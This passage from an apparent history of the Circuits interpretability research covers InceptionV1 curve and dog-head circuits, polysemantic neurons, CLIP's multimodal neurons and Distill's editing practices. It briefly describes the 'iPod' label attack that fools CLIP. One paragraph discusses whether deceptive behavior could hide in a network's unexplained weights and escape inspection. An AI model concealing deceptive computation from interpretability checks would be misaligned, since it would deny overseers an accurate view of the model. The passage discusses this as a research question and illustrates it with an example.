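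Neurons in later layers are harder to test, because drawing a set of artificial dog heads takes much more work than drawing curves. The team suggested rendering them from a three-dimensional model. In his talk, Olah used neuron 4b:409 as an example. Photographs of dogs activate it, but it could be detecting snouts over a large area, or a kind of fur that grows only on the head. The optimized image shows snout, eyes and fur in a particular arrangement, which suggests that the neuron detects heads. This is less evidence than the team had for curves. Olah and colleagues expected to make up for that by examining the weights, because doing so takes about as much effort in late layers as in early ones.

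### Reading a curve detector from its weights

The mixed3b curve detectors get most of their input from simpler curve detectors and line detectors in the previous layer. A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects each simpler detector to each later one. If the two have the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid form a curve, surrounded by small negative or zero weights.

A numerical example shows why such a grid detects a curve. Suppose the positive weights form an arch of five squares, each with weight 1, and every other square has weight −0.2. The later neuron's bias is −2. If the simpler detector has activation 1 at each of the five squares on the arch, the total is 5 − 2 = 3, and the later neuron fires. If the same five activations lie in a straight row that crosses the arch at two squares, the total is 2×1 − 3×0.2 − 2 = −0.6, and ReLU sets it to zero. The later neuron therefore needs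 many small curve segments that line up along a larger curve. (These numbers are made up, but the pattern of signs matches the one the team found.)

Simpler detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arch, so a curve bending the other way suppresses the neuron. If the orientations are close but not identical, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the arch where the two curves align better. When the team compared later detectors at different orientations, they found that the grids of weights rotated with the detectors, a pattern they called an equivariant circuit. The network had to learn each orientation separately from photographs because its designers had not built in this symmetry.

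These regularities are good evidence for the second claim, because weights unrelated to curves would not be expected to form an arch or rotate with the neuron. Still, Olah and colleagues described the earlier curves and lines as only the primary inputs, with a long tail of smaller connections to other features. The essay doesn't give the share of a curve detector's activation that comes from the inputs the team had explained, so a reader cannot tell from it how much these smaller connections contribute.

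### Dog heads facing left and right

The second circuit detects dog heads and spans four layers. InceptionV1 has two mirrored pathways over three layers, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. At each step, neurons in one pathway have negative weights to neurons in the other. Neurons at the end have positive weights from both pathways and fire for a head facing either way. The team called this pattern "unioning over cases". A network could instead recognize a dog from any side by checking for eyes, fur and a snout regardless of position.

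The negative weights make the circuit behave somewhat like XOR, a logical operation that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Suppose the evidence at one place in the picture is 3 for a left-facing head and 0 for a right-facing one. If each pathway subtracts the other's evidence and ReLU replaces negative results with 0, the left pathway carries 3, the right carries 0, and a neuron that adds them gets 3. If the evidence for both is 3, both pathways carry 0 and the neuron gets 0. In the real network the cancellation is only partial, but it increases the contrast between evidence for one orientation and evidence for both.

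The positions of the weights also fit this interpretation. Some neurons detect a head together with a neck, and the head excites each of them only when it is on the correct side. In the last step, left-facing and right-facing heads excite the final neuron in regions that extend from the center in different directions, so the snout ends up in the same place in both cases.

Olah and colleagues were surprised that gradient descent could learn this. They added in a note that some connections bypass the two pathways and lead more directly from parts of a head to the later head detectors. The essay does not compare the strength of these connections with that of the pathways. The deletion experiment Olah reported gives some idea of how important the pathways are, since the deleted neuron detects right-facing heads with necks.

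### Cats, cars and the first idea of superposition

The circuits above work because each neuron has one describable meaning. Neuron 55 of module 4e, which fires for both cats and cars, seems to have several, making it polysemantic. Olah and colleagues considered whether cats and cars might share some subtle property, but rejected the idea because the optimized images show three separate things: a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. They contrasted polysemantic neurons with "pure" ones, which have a single meaning.

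A neuron is polysemantic only if the things it responds to are unrelated. The final dog-head neurons respond to both left-facing and right-facing heads, but they are not polysemantic, because both kinds are dog heads.

That condition is hard to check, since two things that look unrelated may share a property nobody has thought of. The explainer *what are polysemantic neurons* describes a test for one such property, sleekness. If the neuron responds to sleek things in general, snakes and ferrets should excite it too. According to the explainer, researchers who ran such experiments on similar neurons found that they responded only to cats and cars. But a test can rule out only the properties somebody proposes, and Cammarata himself argued in 2026 that 4e:55 detects a V shape common to cats and cars, as thezvi reports in *I Can See Everything*.

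Polysemantic neurons were a serious problem for the project. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 possible connections between meanings, which a researcher can't examine separately. The weight may be large because of one pair and have no useful interpretation for the other 24. Olah and colleagues hoped either to "unfold" a trained network into a larger one with pure neurons or to train networks that did not mix meanings, but they had not done either.

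To explain how the mixture arises, they followed a car feature from one layer to the next. One neuron in mixed4c detects cars, and its weights from earlier features favor wheels at the bottom of the area it covers and windows at the top. In the next layer, it connects to several neurons that mainly detect dogs, rather than to a similar but better car detector. The team called this superposition, meaning that the network spreads one feature over many neurons that also detect other things.

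The layer mixed4c already has a clean car neuron, and the network mixes cars with dogs only in later layers. The Clarity team inferred that the mixture was not a failure to learn the difference, and that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate", meaning that the mixture is useful to the network.

The Clarity team believed that superposition lets a network use fewer neurons. If cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, a few neurons can represent both features, and later layers can still recover the dog signal accurately. This is possible because an $n$-dimensional space can fit only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. Researchers at Anthropic later worked out the mathematics.

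The weights support the observation that a car detector feeds neurons that respond mostly to dogs. They give weaker support to superposition as the explanation, because nobody had shown that the network was short of neurons, or that it would have kept cars separate if it had more. The car circuit also runs from mixed4c to the next layer, while 4e:55 is in a later one, so the essay's example of superposition does not include its best-known polysemantic neuron. Olah and colleagues wrote that polysemantic neurons "seem to" result from superposition, and one traced example could support little more than that.

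They expected motifs, the patterns that recur across circuits, to matter more in the end than individual circuits. Their first three examples were equivariance, unioning over cases and superposition. Someone who understands a motif can apply that knowledge wherever it occurs, which would reduce the work of explaining a network with thousands of neurons. Olah saw a difficulty in searching for motifs systematically, as biologists do. Biologists search networks with few connections, whereas in a neural network nearly every neuron in a layer connects to nearly every neuron in the next.

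### 3,000 of 10,000 neurons

Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 neurons "quite well", or 30% of the total. In his 2020 talk, he also put coverage of early vision, the first few layers, at around 80%. The share in the later layers must therefore be below 30%. Those layers contain the detectors for dogs, cars and other objects that skeptics doubted most.

The figures come from the team's own judgment. Two researchers could disagree about whether they understand a neuron "quite well", and the team had applied all seven arguments to only a few families. Olah did not present the number as a success rate. It mixes neurons that the team had examined but could not explain with neurons it had not yet examined.

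He set the field the harder challenge of understanding one network completely. He thought a single demonstration, however laborious, would profoundly change the discussion about neural networks, but he admitted that it was unclear how to formalize "fully understand". He also left open whether networks contain hidden features that no one notices because each is always a small part of many neurons. If they do, even a catalog of all 10,000 neurons would miss them.

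### Hand-picked examples and the texture objection

*Zoom In* presents three features and three circuits that the team picked because they illustrate its claims well. These examples don't show whether randomly chosen neurons or weights would also support the claims. Olah and colleagues wrote that neurons are typically understandable, but they based "typically" on their own experience from thousands of hours of work. The Tübingen comparison of selected and random channels offers some reassurance, but it measured how well people predict strong activations from pictures and provides little evidence about circuits. Applying the seven arguments to each neuron in a random sample would have answered the objection more directly.

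The other main objection came from research on what image classifiers rely on. Olah and colleagues cite several papers suggesting that networks mostly use texture, local structure or patterns invisible to people. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues reported that networks trained on ImageNet are biased toward texture. In 2019, Brendel and Bethge reported that a model using a "bag" of local features, without regard to their arrangement, came surprisingly close to ordinary networks on ImageNet. Other papers suggest that uninterpretable features matter more than meaningful ones, or that researchers had misunderstood neurons that seemed interpretable. Olah and colleagues thought many of these papers were more careful than their reputation suggested. News articles had presented strong versions of them, and the belief that networks see only texture had become common.

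The dog-head circuit is evidence against that strong version. A detector of fur texture would respond to fur on either side of the neck, but the head-with-neck neurons respond only to a head on the correct side. Deleting one of them also changed the network's answers, so the network uses at least some information about arrangement. This does not rule out a weaker version of the objection, because a network can contain detectors for whole heads and still get most of its accuracy from texture. *Zoom In* does not measure how much each contributes. The connections that bypass the left and right pathways could carry the kind of loosely arranged evidence that the texture papers describe.

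### How far universality reached

Researchers already knew that the first layer of an image network learns Gabor filters, small striped patterns that respond to edges. Olah and colleagues argued that if later layers also have meaningful features, it would not be surprising if those features recurred across networks and similar features connected in similar ways. Earlier studies had found highly correlated neurons in separately trained networks, but correlated neurons may detect different features. For example, a fur texture detector and a dog body detector would fire on many of the same photographs.

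A proper test would identify several features, show that those same features, not just correlated ones, form in many models, and then compare the weights between them. The team had not done this and called its evidence anecdotal. It had found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network, which adds each layer's output to its input. Similar low-level features had also appeared in models trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of places, and in plain convolutional networks trained from scratch.

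This evidence covers a variety of architectures, but only two features, both from early layers, and only networks trained to classify photographs, while the claim is about different tasks as well. Olah mentioned some contrary evidence that certain models trained to play Atari games seemed largely not to learn meaningful features. He still considered it an open question when and why such features form. The claim that they form "across models and tasks" was therefore, in its strongest form, already doubtful when the team was promoting it.

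Universality is not required for circuits research, but whether it holds would determine what researchers should do. Olah and colleagues compared a world without universality to one in which every species had cells with completely different parts. Biologists there would study a few important species and skip the rest. Interpretability researchers would similarly have to concentrate on a few models of particular importance to society and hope that developers did not replace them every year. If universality were true, they could instead build something like a periodic table of visual features and reuse it for each new network.

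Universality might extend to brains. Neuroscientists had found that artificial vision models help to predict the responses of biological neurons, and some believed that brains contain curve detectors too. The strongest evidence would be a feature discovered first in an artificial network and then in an animal. Some neuroscientists told the team that high-low frequency detectors might be a candidate.

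### Neural networks as objects of natural science

Besides its three claims, the essay makes an argument about how to judge interpretability research. It draws on Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, which distinguishes normal science, in which researchers share a framework, from periods when they lack one and struggle to make progress. Tom McGrath of DeepMind had pointed out how well the second description fit interpretability, where researchers did not agree on what to study, which methods to use or how to evaluate a result.

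Olah and colleagues describe two common proposals for evaluating interpretability research. Researchers from deep learning tend to want a benchmark that scores interpretability methods, while those from human-computer interaction prefer to test whether a method helps users, as the Tübingen group did with feature visualization. Both approaches measure usefulness. The essay instead proposes studying a network as biologists study an organism, by making factual claims about it that an experiment could refute.

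They thought researchers rarely did this because true statements about a whole network are hard to find and even hard to formulate. Circuits avoid the problem because they are small. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change after an edit to its weights, and for a very small circuit the prediction can be worked out mathematically. Deleting the head-and-neck neuron and building curve detectors by hand are both tests of this kind, and they are stronger evidence than the appearance of the pictures. The argument is weaker when it moves from small claims to large ones, because the team had not yet explained any behavior of InceptionV1 as a whole in terms of circuits.

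They also addressed a worry that interpretability was too qualitative to be scientific. Early microscopes, they wrote, had little scientific use for around fifty years, until Robert Hooke published drawings of what he saw through one, including the first picture of a cell. This qualitative result changed biology. The example shows that qualitative work can found a science, but it is poor evidence that circuits research will, because histories of science record the successes far better than the many careful descriptions that led nowhere.

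### Doubts from people working on AI safety

The essay also prompted an online discussion among people interested in AI safety, who mostly welcomed it but questioned whether understanding a network's small parts would lead to understanding the whole. One reader brought up Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. A cell's next state is easy to predict, but predicting its state a million steps ahead may require simulating everything in between. Someone could likewise understand every weight in a network and still not understand what the network does.

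Another participant replied that a trained network differs from such a system because it learns from the real world, which is full of large, repeated structures such as trees and cars. A network that predicts things about that world is likely to reflect its structure. This is a plausible reason to expect meaningful features, and it fits with the wheels and windows in the car circuit, but it doesn't guarantee that the whole network is equally orderly.

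A more practical concern was that researchers might find convincing explanations for 95% of a network's weights while the remaining 5% contained something important, such as deceptive behavior. One proposed answer was to rebuild the network from the understood 95% and measure how much performance fell. A large drop would show that the explanations had missed something important. The team's handmade curve detectors are a small version of this experiment, and the full version would cover an entire network.

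Other participants thought that a trait as consequential as deception would probably end up in the unexplained part only if something in the network were actively hiding it. One objection was that if networks rely on patterns people cannot see, as some research on adversarial examples suggests, then hard-to-interpret computation arises without any hiding, and some of it could be important. The team still did not understand 7,000 of InceptionV1's neurons well, so nobody could settle the question by inspecting the network.

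Another doubt concerned residual networks. One commenter, who had not yet read the essay, suspected that their many layers each make a small change to the data and do not build objects out of parts. The team had found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in a 50-layer residual network, so at least some recognizable features do form there. But because it had compared early features, the team could not tell from that comparison whether later layers assemble parts into objects such as dogs or cars.

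## The remaining circuits articles and the end of the Clarity team, 2020–2021

*Zoom In* gave only a sample of the team's evidence. Eight more articles followed it in the Circuits thread, the last in April 2021. Most focus on InceptionV1's early layers, which the team understood best.

### An inventory of early vision

*An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (2020) covers all the neurons in the first five layers and sorts them into "neuron groups" by what they respond to. The team started there because circuits so close to the input are only a few layers deep and involve relatively few neurons. These layers have 64 + 64 + 192 + 256 + 480 = 1,056 neurons, according to the layer sizes that Szegedy and colleagues list. Olah estimated that the team understood about 80% of them, which would be about 850 of the 3,000 neurons it claimed to understand. The remaining 2,150 or so would be about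 a quarter of the neurons in the later layers.

The groups become more elaborate in deeper layers. The layers near the input contain Gabor filters and "Complex Gabor" detectors, which respond to stripes at a given angle largely regardless of where the light and dark bands fall. Neuroscientists call similar neurons in the brain complex cells. By the fifth layer, there are detectors for curves, circles, spirals, triangles, eyes and crude, very small heads.

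Anyone who doubted a label could look up the neuron in OpenAI Microscope, a website OpenAI launched in April 2020 with pictures of the neurons in eight vision networks. It showed a neuron's feature visualizations beside the photographs that activated it, and the team planned to add weights. Cammarata and his co-authors thought these images were usually enough to learn the basics of a neuron family within seconds. They said they had understood the basics of curve detectors at first glance, though establishing the details took much longer.

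### Ten curve neurons

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) report in *Curve Detectors* that they expected to spend a week on the curve family, ten neurons in module mixed3b, but spent months. They claim that curves cause these neurons to fire, that color, brightness and texture make little difference, that the neurons have no meaningful second function, and that together they cover every orientation.

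The team's work with photographs focused on one neuron, 3b:379. Its activation before ReLU averages about −200. It fires in only 11% of cases, and the number of cases falls exponentially as activation rises. To see what the neuron responds to at every level, the team sampled the same number of image patches from each band of 100 activation units. Cammarata then sorted more than 800 patches by hand, without seeing their activations, into curves at the neuron's preferred orientation, imperfect curves, unrelated images, and curves turned more than 45 degrees away. The categories separated cleanly by activation, and the strongest activations came from curves.

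Strong activations are so rare, however, that most of the images he counted as curves activated the neuron weakly or not at all. The team thought labeling errors partly explained this, and weighted each image by how strongly the neuron fired. For example, if a neuron fires at 10 on 99 images and at 1,000 on one, that one image supplies about half of the total activation. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the output of 3b:379.

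Cammarata and colleagues attributed the other 45% to labeling errors and to noisy images that made the neuron misfire. After hundreds of curves, Cammarata had begun to see afterimages and could no longer tell a faint curve from an illusion. When the team visualized the previous-layer features that had excited the neuron, many of the "unrelated" images turned out to contain subtle curves. The team concluded that 3b:379 seemed to be a superhuman curve detector in these cases. That may be right, but it resolves disagreements between the person and the neuron in the neuron's favor. The visualizations are also built from the neuron's own inputs, many of which are line and curve detectors, so they would tend to look curved anyway. A second person who didn't know the hypothesis could have provided a more independent check.

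Artificial drawings avoid the labeling problem because the experimenter knows what is in them. The team drew curves at many radii and orientations, and some of them raised the neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. The team also drew angles and rounded them step by step into arcs. The neurons responded somewhat to angles when one side ran along the preferred curve, and more strongly as the corner became rounder. They also responded partially to straight edges, which one can regard as curves of infinite radius.

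The same drawings showed that barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could change a detector's activation by several standard deviations. Cammarata and colleagues called the detectors "fragile and non-robust" and saw the same problem in other neuron families, as early as the second layer.

The family's coverage of orientations is also incomplete. A plot of the ten neurons' responses has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. "Double curve" detectors, which respond to curves at two orientations, help to fill them. Researchers who later trained sparse autoencoders on these layers found additional curve detectors in the gaps. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) searched DINOv3, a newer image network, for groups of directions instead of single ones. The groups it found spanned two to four dimensions on average, which suggests that many features there are more than single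 directions. Orientation is continuous, so the ten curve "features" in InceptionV1 may likewise be ten samples of one continuous feature.

The team left some details unexplained, including why curve detectors respond weakly to lines perpendicular to the curve, an effect it called combing. The response might help the network because wheels have spokes and clocks have markings, or it might be a side effect of an easy way to build the detector. The team did not clearly favor any explanation. It also acknowledged that some labels are a matter of judgment. Neuron 4a:406, in the next layer, looks like an upward curve detector with odd responses at two other angles, but photographs show that it responds to the tops of cups and pans viewed at a slant.

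### Symmetric families

*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (2020), also by Olah and colleagues, generalizes from the curve detectors to other families of neurons. A family is equivariant if its members detect transformed versions of the same feature. The curve detectors differ by rotation, while the members of other families differ by size, color or mirror reflection.

The grids of weights rotate with the detectors, as *Zoom In* had already reported for curves. Let $W_{\alpha\beta}(p)$ be the weight at position $p$ of the grid that connects an earlier detector with orientation $\alpha$ to a later one with orientation $\beta$, and let $R_\phi$ be a rotation by the angle $\phi$. Then, approximately,

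$$W_{\alpha+\phi,\;\beta+\phi}(R_\phi\, p) = W_{\alpha\beta}(p).$$

A researcher who has understood the grids for one curve detector therefore has a good account of the other nine.

In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) found the same rotational symmetry in neurons that fire where fine detail meets a smooth area. Each neuron prefers a limited range of orientations, and together they span the full circle. The article also examines how the network builds these neurons. The weights supported the explanation that each neuron places the earlier layer's detectors for fine detail and for smoothness side by side, rather than drawing on transition detectors already present in that layer. The team combined the many contributing neurons into two generic components, one for high frequencies and one for low, as the newsletter Dynamically Typed describes in *Distill: High-Low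 Frequency Detectors*.

A neuron can detect a boundary between fine detail and smoothness without identifying the kind of detail. Suppose a neuron gives fine detail a weight of 1 on the left and −1 on the right, and smoothness the opposite weights. If there is fine detail of strength 3 on the left and smoothness of strength 2 on the right, the total is 3 + 2 = 5. If fine detail of strength 3 covers both sides, the total is 3 − 3 = 0.

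### Writing a curve detector by hand

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested this account of how the network computes curves. They wrote the weights of a curve-detecting network by hand and compared it with the one that gradient descent had produced. The author who chose the weights did so without looking at those of InceptionV1. Olah's 2020 talk calls this a "clean room reimplementation", a software term for rewriting a program from a description of what it does without copying its code.

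The handmade network copies the five-layer sequence the team had found. Gabor filters feed rough line detectors called "proto-lines". These feed proper line detectors and small early curves, which feed the final curve detectors. At the later steps, the positive weights lie along the shape to be detected, as in the trained network. The network has about 50,000 parameters, or 0.7% of the roughly 7 million in InceptionV1. A short program could fill them in because each pattern repeats at many angles, which reduces what a person has to specify about fiftyfold, to roughly a thousand numbers.

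The team then showed both networks the same artificial curves and plotted how strongly their curve neurons fired. Across a range of radii and orientations, the handmade neurons approximated the trained ones. This is strong evidence that the team understood how InceptionV1 detects the shape of a curve. The team did not copy trained weights, so the detector would probably have failed if they had misunderstood an important step.

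But the handmade detectors only approximately matched the trained ones, and only on drawings that varied in the properties the theory already covered. Unlike the trained detectors, they were not robust to changes in color and texture. That robustness is a large part of what makes the trained detectors useful, since photographs contain shadows, fur and cluttered backgrounds, and the theory did not account for it. *Image Model Interpretability*, a community list of open problems, still includes the questions of how well people can hand-code curve detectors, whether they can include color, and how much performance they can recover.

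Philosophers of science are interested in the experiment because it resembles a strategy from biology: take a mechanism apart, work out which parts perform which functions, and put it together again. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) concludes from this resemblance that the team's analysis accurately reflects how the curve circuit is organized. That seems fair for the part of the computation that deals with shape, but it is too strong for the whole circuit, since the smaller connections that the team could not explain may make the trained neurons tolerate color and texture.

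### How the architecture shapes the features

Two articles from April 2021 deal with larger patterns in the network. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss and colleagues studied layers designed with parallel branches. Dynamically Typed's *Distill: Branch Specialization* reports that all 30 curve-related neurons in mixed3b are in one of its four branches, the one with 5×5 filters. That branch has 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. If the 30 had been placed at random, the chance of all of them being there would be below one in $10^{22}$.

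Larger filters suit curves, and that alone could explain this case. "Branch Specialization" instead suggested a feedback loop. If an earlier layer in a branch happens to form a few line detectors, the next layer in that branch can use them to build curves, which in turn favors more line detectors in the earlier layer. AlexNet, an image network from 2012, is a better test because its designers split some layers into two halves with filters of the same size. One half still came to specialize in black-and-white edges and the other in color.

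*Weight Banding*, by Petrov and colleagues, examines the horizontal stripes that the weights form in the final convolutional layer of common vision networks. These networks average each channel over all positions before classifying, which discards information about where things are. The researchers proposed that the stripes preserve some information about vertical position. When they trained a network on photographs turned by 90 degrees, the stripes turned as well. A network without the averaging step did not form them.

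These articles partly answered a question Olah raised in his talk about how a network's architecture influences its features. They also give researchers reason not to read too much into the features of a single network, since some may come from its designers' choices.

### Vision in a game-playing agent

In his talk, Olah also announced a forthcoming paper by Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI, on when meaningful features form, since networks trained to play Atari games seemed largely to lack them. Hilton, Cammarata, Carter, Goh and Olah published *Understanding RL Vision* in Distill in November 2020. In reinforcement learning (RL), a network learns by trial and error from rewards.

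"Understanding RL Vision" studied an agent that plays CoinRun, a simple game in which a character must avoid saws and enemies to reach a coin. A program generates a new level for each game, so the agent cannot memorize the levels. The team grouped the network's channels into a handful of features and found some that corresponded to saws, enemies and the coin. When the team edited the weights to make the agent blind to one kind of hazard, the agent failed much more often because of that hazard. Deleting the dog-head neuron in InceptionV1 provided the same sort of evidence.

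When Hilton and colleagues trained the agent on a fixed set of 100 levels, its features became much harder to interpret. They proposed that interpretable features form when the training data are diverse enough, which would also explain the Atari case, since an Atari game shows much the same screens every time. Their experiment varied one factor in one game, so it supports the hypothesis but does not establish it for other tasks. If the hypothesis is correct, universality depends on diverse training data, a condition that *Zoom In* did not state.

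### Multimodal Neurons

The team's other major publication of 2021 was *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, by Goh, Cammarata, Voss and colleagues. The paper is about the image network in CLIP, an OpenAI system that also has a text network. The two networks were trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. A user can therefore classify images by typing a caption for each category, and CLIP picks the caption whose vector is closest to the image's.

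Goh and colleagues compared some of CLIP's neurons to one that Quiroga and colleagues had reported in a patient's brain in 2005, which responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name. CLIP's Spider-Man neuron responds to photographs of a person in the costume, to sketches, and to the word "spider" written in a picture. The image network receives only pixels, so it must have learned to read the word. The team also found neurons for famous people, regions, emotions, religions and holidays. One neuron for positive feeling responded to "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias".

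The researchers studied the neurons with feature visualization and photographs from a dataset. For a neuron that responds to Donald Trump, they also hand-labeled images at different levels of activation, much as Cammarata had done for curves. Photographs and caricatures of Trump activated it most, and pictures of close associates such as Mike Pence activated it less. The Spider-Man neuron likewise responded to other heroes and villains from the films. These neurons therefore represent a subject and its associations, some of which are stereotypes. An "immigration" neuron responded to Latin America and a "terrorism" neuron to the Middle East.

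These neurons complicate the test for polysemantic neurons. A photograph, a drawing and a written word are related by meaning but look almost nothing alike, so someone who knew only about edges and textures would call a neuron that responds to all three polysemantic. Whether a neuron has one meaning or several therefore depends on what the person judging it already knows.

The team also predicted that a written word could make CLIP misidentify an object, because the same neurons respond to the object and to its name. When the researchers attached a piece of paper reading "iPod" to a Granny Smith apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod with near certainty. Others objected that CLIP had to choose from single words, none of which described an apple with a label on it. CLIP did much better with longer, more accurate captions. Stanislav Fort then found that writing the correct category on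 each picture in a standard test set raised CLIP's accuracy from 87.37% to 100%.

The method had limits here too. CLIP can often tell that a photograph shows San Francisco, but the team could not find a neuron for the city or a simple combination of others, such as "California" plus "city". San Francisco may be one of the hidden features Olah had wondered about in 2020, spread thinly over many neurons. The article mainly presents evidence about what neurons respond to, with little on the weights that produce those responses. It therefore extends the team's first claim, about features, to a much larger and newer network, but adds little support for the second, about circuits.

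### Where the team went

Olah left OpenAI around the end of 2020, before much of this work came out. ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, dates five of the thread's nine articles and *Multimodal Neurons* to 2021 in its list for Nick Cammarata. Some of the research was older. According to the author notes to *Curve Circuits*, much of the work on curve neurons was done before the decision to divide it into separate articles, and the notes to *Curve Detectors* date the first experiments to mid-2018.

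Published author lists show where several of the others worked later. Carter went to Anthropic, where he and Olah helped write a 2025 paper on circuit tracing, according to the reference list in Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*. Cammarata and Goh were still publishing with OpenAI in 2023, on a method for explaining neurons automatically. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, also from 2023, credits Petrov and Voss. Schubert appears on none of these lists. The lists show that the group split, with much of it still at OpenAI two years after Olah left, but not when or why anyone moved.

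The thread stopped after *Weight Banding*, although its page still has a notice that more articles are coming. Outside interest had been growing when it ended. In January 2021 the public chat channel had more than 600 members, twice as many as at the time of Olah's talk. OpenAI continued to do interpretability research, but with other methods.

### Questions the thread left open

The clearest gap concerns universality, the third claim in *Zoom In*. The team planned three articles on curve-detecting neurons, covering their behavior, their circuits, and how they compare across models, but the last never appeared. It would have come closest to the proper test that *Zoom In* called for. The evidence for universality therefore remained as anecdotal as it had been in March 2020.

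Polysemantic neurons also remained an obstacle. The curve family was a good subject partly because each of its neurons seemed to have one meaning, and the methods that worked on them depended on this. None of the later articles showed how to separate the meanings of a neuron such as 4e:55. Olah had asked how common such neurons are and whether anyone could detect them without a person inspecting each one, and the thread answered neither question.

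It also did not explain how features and circuits develop during training, or how to study networks far larger than InceptionV1. Understanding ten neurons in detail had taken months, and CLIP was already much larger. In his talk, Olah suggested two ways to reduce the work. Researchers could look for a hierarchy in which many circuits form a larger unit, or they could study only the differences between two networks instead of starting again with each new model. Goh had unpublished work on the second idea.

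## How the Distill journal edited, taught and closed, 2017–2021

The Circuits thread appeared in Distill, a journal Olah had helped to found. Several practices in the circuits articles, such as the notes on who did what, came from Distill. The journal stopped taking submissions about three months after the thread's last article. The editors closed it partly because they had come to doubt that such work belonged in a journal, and this doubt is relevant to judging the articles.

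### Giving explanations the standing of papers

Olah and Shan Carter launched Distill on March 20, 2017, while both worked at Google Brain. OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research, a research group at the start-up investor Y Combinator, supported it. The first article dates from September 2016, when the journal was still informal. In their launch announcement, Carter and Olah wrote that machine learning had no venue for interactive work, which therefore often did not count as a real academic contribution.

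Olah (2017) gave more personal reasons on his blog when he said he would stop writing deep-learning articles there. People had read his articles more than two million times, but explaining other people's discoveries felt second-rate to him in a field that rewards new results. A personal blog also gives its owner most of the credit, which makes it a poor place for joint work.

Olah and Carter (2017) set out the theory behind the journal in *Research Debt*. Making an idea easy to understand takes work, which they call interpretive labor, and research debt is what builds up when nobody does it. If each of N researchers explains an idea once and reads everyone else's explanations, each spends roughly a + bN, where a is the effort of explaining and b the effort of understanding one colleague. Putting more work into an explanation raises a for the writer but lowers b for every reader. If ten extra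 hours of writing save each reader 15 minutes, 40 readers together save as much time as the writer spent.

Olah and Carter thought many researchers would like to do this work but had no career path in it, because others did not see it as research. They hoped a journal would change that. Distill registered its articles with CrossRef, which issues permanent identifiers for papers, and Google Scholar listed them. The journal refused articles that largely repeated work published elsewhere, so that nobody would see it as a place for blog posts accompanying "real" papers. It also offered $10,000 prizes for outstanding explanations, and Olah put $25,000 of his own money into the prize fund.

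Olah knew from experience how much outside approval can do. In a 2021 podcast interview, *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, he recalled that the adults in his life became supportive only after he received $100,000 to pursue his own work.

### What an article contained

A Distill article is a web page whose diagrams respond to the reader. In one early example, readers can move the cursor over a diagram to see how a neural Turing machine, a network with a separate memory, shifts its attention across stored values. Gabriel Goh, who later joined the Clarity team, wrote an article on momentum, a method that lets gradient descent carry over part of its previous step. According to the editors in *Distill Update 2018*, building an interactive diagram for the article exposed gaps in Goh's own understanding.

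Several articles also linked to notebooks, which are web pages of runnable code. Readers could use them to reproduce a diagram and change the experiment without installing anything. By August 2018 more than 6,000 people had opened a notebook, about 3% of those who had viewed the articles. That is a small share, but few readers try to repeat an experiment from an ordinary paper, which can take days to set up.

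Articles came with notes on each author's contribution. According to the notes for *Research Debt*, Olah did most of the writing and Carter the illustrations. Similar notes in *Zoom In* show which member of the Clarity team worked out which result. Each article also invited readers to report mistakes, and *Research Debt* links to a record of every change since publication.

Distill reviewed articles on GitHub, the code-hosting site. According to its submission rules, reviewers checked whether an article advanced the field's discussion, communicated exceptionally well, and was honest, including about its weaknesses. An editor's first check took one to four weeks, and peer review took one to three months. When the journal published an article, it made the files and reviews public. If it rejected one, the authors could keep them private. After publication, readers could raise objections, and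 the moderators could display a serious one in the article's margin if the author did not address it.

### The discussion article and the thread

In August 2019, Distill tried a new format to discuss a paper from that May. In it, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues had argued that adversarial examples arise from "non-robust features", patterns that people can't see but that help predict an image's category. They altered images slightly so that a classifier mistook them for another category, labeled them with that wrong category, and trained a new network on them. The labels looked wrong to a person, but the new network still learned to classify ordinary images correctly. The result challenged the expectation that networks use features people recognize, and Olah listed the paper in his 2020 talk among the work skeptical of meaningful neurons.

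Olah and Ludwig Schubert invited researchers to comment publicly on the paper, and *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collected six comments. Some commenters spent weeks on theirs. Goh and Preetum Nakkiran had both been skeptical, but each rebuilt the paper's wrong-label experiment and got the same result. Nakkiran also constructed adversarial examples that taught a new network nothing about ordinary images, so at least some adversarial examples are plain errors rather than useful patterns. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original researchers replied that they had never meant to rule this out and promised to clarify this in the paper.

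The same paper went through ordinary peer review at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. NeurIPS (2019) summarized the reviews by calling it "a very good paper" and asked the researchers to make the changes they had already proposed. One reviewer asked how they avoided overfitting and why they had chosen a particular measure of distance, and was satisfied with the written answers. Distill's discussion went deeper, since people repeated the experiments. But few papers would attract that much work, because this one was already famous, the researchers had released their code and data, and the editors had recruited some people who were already studying the results.

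In 2020 Distill tried a format called the thread, planning two before deciding whether to keep it. The editors had worried since 2018 that their high standards kept authors from sharing early results. In a thread, researchers could publish a short article on a topic too narrow for a normal paper, such as one family of neurons, and add more as the work went on. The organizers described the format as a cross between a Twitter thread, an academic workshop and a book of collected essays.

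Existing contributors to the Circuits thread decided which new articles to include, and an uninvolved editor decided only if they disagreed. This made publication easier, but articles could appear without first convincing an outsider. An independent reviewer of *Curve Detectors*, for example, might have asked for a second person to sort the image patches.

### Readers, citations and the charge of a house journal

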